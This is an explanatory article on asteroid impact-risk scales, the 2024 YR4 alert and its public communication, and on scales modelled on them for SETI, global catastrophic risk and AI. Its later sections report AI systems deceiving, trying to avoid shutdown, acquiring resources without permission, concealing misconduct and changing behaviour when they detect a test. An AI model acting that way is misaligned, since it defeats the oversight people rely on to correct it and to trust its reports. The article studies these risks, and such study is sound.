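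IAWN's thresholds for a notice differ from the Torino scale's. IAWN warns of any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. At YR4's speed and density, an asteroid has to be about 28 metres wide to reach 1 megaton, so governments could receive a formal warning about an asteroid that the Torino scale rates 0. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) also records a plan to notify governments again if YR4's probability rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground. The Torino scale has no step at 10%, so YR4 would have stayed at 3 while governments began preparing for an impact.

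The Palermo scale, which specialists use, made YR4 look less alarming. For an energy of 8 megatons, its formula gives YR4 a peak value of about −0.16, which means the predicted impact was about 70% as likely as a random one over the same period. That value depends on the 2002 estimate of the background hazard, which implies an impact of that energy about every 180 years. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts by asteroids of YR4's size at about 5,000 years. With his figure, the predicted impact was about 20 times as likely as a random one, and the Palermo value would have been about +1.3. If the longer interval is right, the Palermo scale greatly understated how unusual the prediction was.

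### A rise that astronomers expected

Astronomers at CNEOS had forecast that the probability would rise. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia simulated future observations for many of the orbits that still fitted the data, and told NASA there was a 70% chance that the probability would go above 1%. That forecast looks somewhat too high, because a fair probability can double at most half the time and YR4's was still only 0.55% on 21 January. But it was right that the probability would rise. On 22 January Paul Chodas said that the figure could reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

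These forecasts helped NASA's managers prepare. The public had only the level's description, which includes a prediction of an eventual return to 0 but no warning that the probability of impact may rise first. Borzych notes that reporters kept asking why the probability was changing. A sentence in the description about the likely rise would have answered them in advance.

CNEOS computed the peak impact probability of 3.1% on 18 February after adding one position from each of two telescopes, while ESA's centre had 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. New measurements that evening lowered the CNEOS figure to 2.5%, and by 20 February it was well below 1%.

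YR4 might never have been rated level 3 if the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020. Radar measures an asteroid's distance much more precisely than photographs can. Farnocchia estimated that by 2 January Arecibo alone could have determined YR4's path as precisely as ordinary telescopes and the James Webb Space Telescope did over several months. The Goldstone radar in California had a chance to observe the asteroid until about 29 December, but its three operators were away for the holidays and nobody had yet confirmed that the asteroid was important.

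### A possible impact on the Moon

After the all-clear, some of YR4's possible paths still crossed the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact in December 2032 had risen to 3.8% by the spring of 2025. Webb measured the asteroid's position again on 11 May, when it was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and the chance rose to 4.3%. The chance of an Earth impact had never been that high, but the possible lunar impact had no Torino level because the scale covers only collisions with Earth.

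Neither IAWN nor NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts, although such an impact could affect spacecraft near the Moon and satellites in high Earth orbit. In February 2026 IAWN's steering committee decided that impacts on other bodies did not require formal alerts. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) adds that the committee might notify people at a higher level if an impact threatened humans there. Webb's observations that month ruled out a lunar impact by 2024 YR4. Without them, astronomers would have had to wait until June 2028, when the asteroid could next be observed from the ground.

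### How well the public was informed

NASA's review of the episode came out in May 2025. Its author, Todd Borzych, was a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. He and his colleagues interviewed 36 specialists and went through 900 emails, along with news reports and messages between astronomers. Borzych concluded that NASA and IAWN had sent every notice their rules required, and that YR4 was "generally a public relations success".

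He credits openness and coordination. ESA advised people answering reporters to give the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Billings, by contrast, had advised keeping probabilities out of public discussion. NASA said little at first to avoid dramatising a threat that would probably disappear. ESA released more information somewhat earlier, so a few outlets thought NASA wasn't engaged.

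The YR4 case supported Binzel's argument that astronomers could not keep a possible impact quiet. Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, warned colleagues on 22 January that the asteroid might attract attention before the formal notice because the data were public. A week later her predecessor, Lindley Johnson, asked outside organisations not to publish maps of where YR4 might hit. NASA thought such a map would mislead people because it leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid could pass safely.

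NASA had a sound reason for not publishing a map, but an amateur published one anyway, and it was fairly accurate. A newspaper then redrew it to include several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map with the chance of a miss printed on it might have done less harm.

Borzych found that most coverage was factual, but the articles he lists include a Tech Times story about a "world-breaker", which is absurd for an asteroid about 60 metres wide. CBS News and Live Science were among the outlets that called YR4 a "city killer". Like the Broomfield scale, that nickname describes the damage and omits the probability. It was a reasonable description of what YR4 might do to a city, but the asteroid had at least a 97% chance of missing.

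None of this shows how people understood level 3. The review's analysis of 70 major articles records whether they credited NASA, ESA, JPL and CNEOS. Its interviews were with people who work in planetary defence, and it includes no survey of the public. Its favourable conclusion therefore rests on headlines and expert opinion, and comes from the office that coordinated much of the response. The review is good evidence that the agencies avoided the confusion of 1998 and 2002, but it doesn't show whether a reader who saw "3 out of 10" thought of a 3% chance, a 30% chance or something else.

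The review found that the notices had not reached some astronomers who needed them. Astronomers who study the composition and size of asteroids did not routinely check the lists of possible impacts. By the time many of them heard about YR4, it was too faint for NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii. CNEOS also suggested that NASA approve the release of basic facts in advance, including the impact probability and the Torino level, so that staff could post them without waiting for permission.

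### More alerts to come

Asteroids currently reach level 1 two or three times a year, and two new instruments should raise that number. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will scan the sky repeatedly for ten years, and NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, no earlier than September 2027. Together they may find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do, which would mean more asteroids whose early orbits are too uncertain to rule out an impact.

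The number of alerts may grow more slowly than the number of discoveries, because the same telescopes will also help rule out impacts. NEO Surveyor would probably have spotted YR4 a month or two earlier and followed it for a few weeks longer. Estimates from the experts Borzych consulted range from several level 1 objects a year to one a month.

The number of serious alarms is also limited, however good the telescopes are. If asteroids of YR4's size hit Earth once in 5,000 years and the computed probabilities are well calibrated, on average at most one such asteroid should reach 1% for every 50 years of possible impact dates. Smaller asteroids hit more often, so they can cause more alarms. Better telescopes should therefore mostly add level 1 ratings and alerts about small objects.

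Astronomers have begun to use level 1 as an internal alert. After YR4, one team that studies asteroids' composition added objects at level 1 or above to its automatic alerts. IAWN tested a similar alert when 2025 FA22 reached level 1 on 25 April 2025, and the asteroid returned to level 0 within days. This use is sensible because early observations are the most valuable. But the scale publicly labels level 1 "Normal", so reporters who see astronomers redirecting telescopes may reasonably wonder why.

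The Torino scale was still in general use in late 2026. *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper I*, a September 2026 proposal for a new space telescope, calls the Torino and Palermo scales the most widely used tools for assessing impact risk. It says people often interpret level 2 or higher on the Torino scale as a temporary warning. However, the official text for level 2 says there is no cause for public attention or concern.

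## Scales modelled on it for AI and other global risks

### Two copies from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The first scale modelled on the Torino scale was the Rio scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed in 2000 for rating claims to have detected extraterrestrial intelligence. Like the Torino scale, it combines likelihood and magnitude. A claim's score, which runs up to 10, is its credibility multiplied by its consequences, according to *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018). A revision proposed in 2018 gives up to 10 points for consequences, depending on how near the source is, whether people could communicate with it and whether the sender knows about humanity.

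Under that revision, a claim needs a credibility of at least 10% to reach 1. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) gives a radio signal called blc1 one chance in 100,000 of having an interstellar origin. Even with all 10 points for consequences, its score would be 0.0001, which rounds to 0. The astronomers who analysed blc1 complained that the scale gave them little information about such signals. Asteroid specialists devised the Palermo scale because they had the same problem with level 0.

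In *The Loeb Scale*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) rate objects that enter the solar system from interstellar space by how artificial they seem. Their scale keeps the Torino scale's eleven whole numbers and five colours but drops the calculation. They want the IAU to adopt it, as it did the Torino scale. Level 8 means confirmed alien technology that will miss Earth, while 9 and 10 mean confirmed alien technology on course for a regional or global impact. The lower levels depend on verbal criteria such as an unusual shape. A month later, Trivedi and Loeb (2025) supplied a formula in *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*.

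Eldadi and colleagues put two of the three known interstellar objects at level 4. They rated 3I/ATLAS that highly partly because its orbit lies within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, which has a 0.2% chance of happening at random. But anyone who checks enough features of an object will find one that is unlikely. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) calls such a scale premature, because astronomers don't yet know enough about ordinary interstellar objects to judge whether a given one is strange.

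### Six colours for every risk to humanity

A more ambitious scale modelled on the Torino scale covers all global catastrophic and existential risks. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) wanted to replace bare statements such as "nuclear war has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity". They use human extinction as their reference point. Many definitions of existential risk also include the loss of humanity's potential, but Turchin and Denkenberger consider this unmeasurable.

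They object to bare probabilities for several reasons. Extinction can happen only once, so its probability can't be inferred from how often it happens. People can only look back on a past that humanity survived, which makes extinction seem rarer than it may be. There is little data on risks other than natural hazards, and they consider one survey's estimate of a 19% chance of extinction this century meaninglessly precise. A single figure also doesn't show whether a danger is growing, how soon officials must act, or whether the estimate assumes that someone will try to prevent the catastrophe.

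Some of these complaints apply equally to colour ratings. Turchin and Denkenberger address them by estimating each risk over the next 100 years, assuming that nobody tries to prevent it and that no other catastrophe comes first. Anyone giving a probability could state the same assumptions.

They use very wide probability intervals to avoid false precision. Orange, yellow and green each cover a factor of 100, while red covers only a factor of 10, to distinguish the worst risks more finely. They matched the colours to six levels of action that Tonn and Stiefel had proposed for preventing extinction.

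| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Matching action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Impact of a dinosaur-killing asteroid |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
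| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | Uncontrolled AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Economy on an extreme war footing | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

Turchin and Denkenberger say they took the idea of wide intervals from the Torino scale, which they mistakenly describe as having five probability intervals, each a factor of 100 from the next. The Torino scale has fixed probability cuts only at 1% and 99%, and its other boundaries also depend on energy. They also argue that a 5% and a 25% chance of an asteroid impact call for nearly the same preventive action, but IAWN planned to notify governments again if the impact probability for 2024 YR4 passed 10%.

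### Where the colours come from

To fit lesser disasters onto the same scale, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a global catastrophe (one that kills a billion people or more) has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance. Multiplying each disaster's probability by the corresponding chance reproduces nearly all the colours they assign.

| Risk | Size of catastrophe | Chance in 100 years | Implied chance of extinction | Their colour |
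|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Collapse of civilisation | 0.001–0.01% | 0.0001–0.001% | Green |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Collapse of civilisation | 0.01–0.1% | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |
| Global warming | Global catastrophe | 0.1–1% | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |
| Natural pandemic | Global catastrophe | 1–10% | 0.01–0.1% | Yellow |
| 10% fall in world food production | Global catastrophe | 10–100% | 0.1–1% | Orange |
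| Full-scale nuclear war | Collapse of civilisation | 1–10% | 0.1–1% | Orange |
| Nanotechnology | End of all life on Earth | 0.1–1% | 0.1–1% | Orange |
| Synthetic biology | Human extinction | 1–10% | 1–10% | Orange |
| Non-aligned AI | End of all life on Earth | 1–10% | 1–10% | Red |

The exception is AI, whose probability would make it orange. A tenfold increase for risks that would end all life on Earth would make AI red and leave nanotechnology orange, but Turchin and Denkenberger give no such rule. They say experts may agree on red for AI without a reliable probability, because the experts know how serious the risk is. The colour then shows how much prevention the experts think is necessary. The actions matched to the colour are a poor guide for AI, since rationing and population control have no obvious bearing on it.

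Experts may also adjust a risk's colour for urgency. Urgency depends on when people have to act, so a disaster late in the century may need attention now. A risk that calls for action within about five years may go up one colour, and purple is for a catastrophe that has begun or could begin at any moment. Turchin and Denkenberger warn against raising urgent risks too far, since there will always be a smaller, more pressing danger to distract from the long term. They would also use purple if strong AI were certain to arrive within 100 years and would probably be harmful, although this doesn't strictly fit their definition.

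Unlike a Torino level, each colour applies to a whole class of risk. Asteroids are rated green based on the combined danger from all of them, known and unknown. The colour would have stayed green throughout the alarms over Apophis and YR4, and turned purple only if astronomers had found a large asteroid on its way to Earth.

### Who would use the colours

Turchin and Denkenberger intended the colours to help the public decide which projects and politicians to support, help policymakers compare risks, and give researchers from different fields a common basis for argument. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they suggested that a group of experts announce the colours. They expected this to correct the public's habit of worrying too much about asteroids compared with AI.

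One reader there asked why global warming ranked so low when some warming was almost certain to cause problems. The reply was that only runaway warming counted. Moderate warming might take a very large toll over time, but including gradual harm would mean including cancer too. Another reader thought AI might destroy every civilisation in the visible universe. Turchin and Denkenberger's side answered that AI would destroy only young civilisations, because mature ones would have AI of their own.

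One reader of Turchin and Denkenberger's post on LessWrong, another forum, thought the colours too simple for people interested in global risks, and perhaps even for a curious layman, and preferred the chart that shows size and probability separately. The same reader asked where anyone would use the scale, since the important conversations were happening at a more technical level in US government departments. The reply was that the United Nations would probably one day create a committee on global risks, which would use the scale. Astronomers already had an international body, the IAU, when they adopted the Torino scale.

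### Dorigo's Torino scale for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a scale for AI alone in an article for Science 2.0, after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He sorts threats into three levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, with boundaries at 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Low severity means limited effects, medium means major disruption to society, and high means an existential threat.

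He applies this to seven threats:

- AI traders that disrupt the stock market
- loss of trust in news, which he considers practically certain already
- social disruption from job automation
- harm from freely available tools, such as chatbots that do students' homework
- AI weapons
- handing critical systems over to algorithms
- a superintelligence whose goals conflict with humanity's

Each gets ratings for the short term (10 years), the medium term (30 years) and the long term, for which he gives no length.

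An existential threat scores 10 if its likelihood is above 0.01%, and 9 if it is lower. Medium-severity threats score from 4 to 8 and low-severity ones from 0 to 4. Dorigo wants to draw attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity, but his rule mostly ranks them by severity. An existential threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening scores 9, above a major social disruption that is certain to happen. He rates the severity of AI weapons as "medium to high", so they could score either 10 or somewhere from 4 to 8.

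His 10 also means something very different from a Torino 10. The Torino scale begins to count destruction as global at an impact of 100,000 megatons. If an impact of that size has a probability of 0.0001, raising the probability to the power 3/2 gives 0.000001, and multiplying by the energy gives 0.1, the boundary between levels 1 and 2. At odds just over 1 in 10,000, the impact therefore rates 2, a level officially described as no cause for public attention. An existential threat from AI at the same odds scores 10 on his scale, while the impact would need a probability of 99% to score 10 on the Torino scale.

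The comparison is a little unfair, since 100,000 megatons would probably not cause human extinction. The impact that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons. A repeat with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening would rate about 6, which is still far from a certain collision. Someone who knows the Torino scale and sees a 10 for superintelligence would conclude that disaster is certain, when Dorigo may mean a 0.02% chance.

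Dorigo admits his likelihoods are "totally arbitrary" and his severities debatable, and says nobody should allocate resources by the scores. He thinks the exercise is useful because people who disagree about exact numbers have to explain why. That is a reasonable use for a worksheet among specialists, but a public scale needs numbers its readers can accept as stated.

### Later scales for AI

More recent AI scales also have numbered or named levels, but they draw on other models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They look for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published their report, lists these levels:

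| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such behaviour |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work and harm is hard to contain |

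This scale is based on what has already happened, so it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The report finds examples of all seven behaviours in systems in use, which by its own definitions puts AI at level 2 or higher. The exact level is harder to determine. For instance, strategic concealment is a sign of level 4, but a model that conceals its actions only in a laboratory test would seem to belong at level 1.

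*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, grades loss of control by its outcome instead. A "deviation" causes harm below the level of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. The grades were needed because existing definitions varied widely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the term technically covers both a chatbot getting around a safety rule and a superintelligence seizing resources around the world.

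### How far the analogy with asteroids holds

Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary far more than the first impact probabilities for YR4, which were within 20% of one another. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance over a century would be 1 in 5 billion for the lowest estimate and 88% for the highest. On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, the first is white and the second is red.

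Harm from AI also has no common unit like the megaton. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. In the survey, a harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy. Turchin and Denkenberger set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a billion deaths, a thousand times as many.

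*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to put all kinds of harm on one six-level scale. Each level's upper limit in deaths is a product of successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21. Before rounding, the limits are 21, 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million, about 500 million and about 117 billion. The study then matches other kinds of harm to these levels, so Brexit shares level 4 with the Iraq War. Hurricane Katrina is an example of level 3, but it did about $125 billion of damage, which would put it in the top category of the expert survey.

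The lack of a background rate rules out an AI version of the Palermo scale, but it matters less for the Torino scale, whose formula doesn't use one. Even for asteroids, the rate can be uncertain, as the conflicting estimates for YR4's size class showed.

A predicted impact has a date, after which the threat is over. AI scales use periods instead, ranging from five years in the expert survey to 100 for Turchin and Denkenberger, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. Two months of observations settled whether YR4 would hit Earth, but observations don't resolve AI risk so quickly. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% a century, spread evenly, a decade without one would have a probability of about 99%, against nearly 100% if AI were harmless. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that AI is harmless.

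A scale also needs someone to assign the levels. In astronomy, recognised centres publish their calculations, and the International Astronomical Union endorsed the Torino scale. For loss of control over AI, by contrast, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments don't share a framework for analysing the risk, and that experts disagree about which capabilities lead to it.

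The most awkward difference between asteroids and AI is that warnings can change AI risk. An asteroid stays on the same path whatever level astronomers announce, unless someone sends a spacecraft to deflect it, but governments and companies can respond to a warning by changing how they build and use AI. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. With practical, cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above 10%. A single public level would have to assume one of these scenarios, and if a warning led people to take precautions, its rating would look exaggerated afterwards.

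The Institute for Security and Technology reports that some AI systems also change their behaviour when they detect a test. A system that hides its misconduct well would keep both the number of known incidents and the warning level down.

### The case for a rough scale

People compare global risks even when no one can calculate them, and they use words that mean different things to different speakers. Binzel devised his index to solve the same problem for asteroids. A shared colour scale would at least show where two experts disagree.

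Some comparisons can also hold despite large errors in the estimates. Turchin and Denkenberger's lowest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 1%, and their highest for asteroids is 0.001%. Even if they overestimated the risk from AI a hundredfold, it would still rank above asteroids. This is a good argument for a rough ranking, but it won't persuade experts whose estimates for AI are many thousands of times lower.

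Eldadi and colleagues argue instead that levels nobody has ever used still help institutions prepare. They say the Torino scale's high levels prompted billions of dollars of spending on planetary defence, but give no evidence that the scale caused the spending. In *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (2025), they also cite Apophis as proof that the public can follow a changing risk when NASA lowers the threat level gradually. But Apophis's level for 2029 rose to 4 and then dropped to 0 in a single step, and few people were paying attention.

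The comparison with the international scale for nuclear accidents is more useful. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have received its highest rating, 7. It rates accidents after they happen, so it needs no forecast. A similar scale for AI incidents would avoid most of the difficulties with probabilities and dates, but it would still need an agreed measure of harm and a trusted body to apply it. It also could not warn of a catastrophe that came without smaller incidents first.

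*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential. This is a further obstacle for a scale meant to rouse the public, although the study compared themes rather than ways of presenting a rating, so a number or colour might still help. But the Torino scale offers little precedent for this use, because its wording since 2005 has mostly been reassuring.
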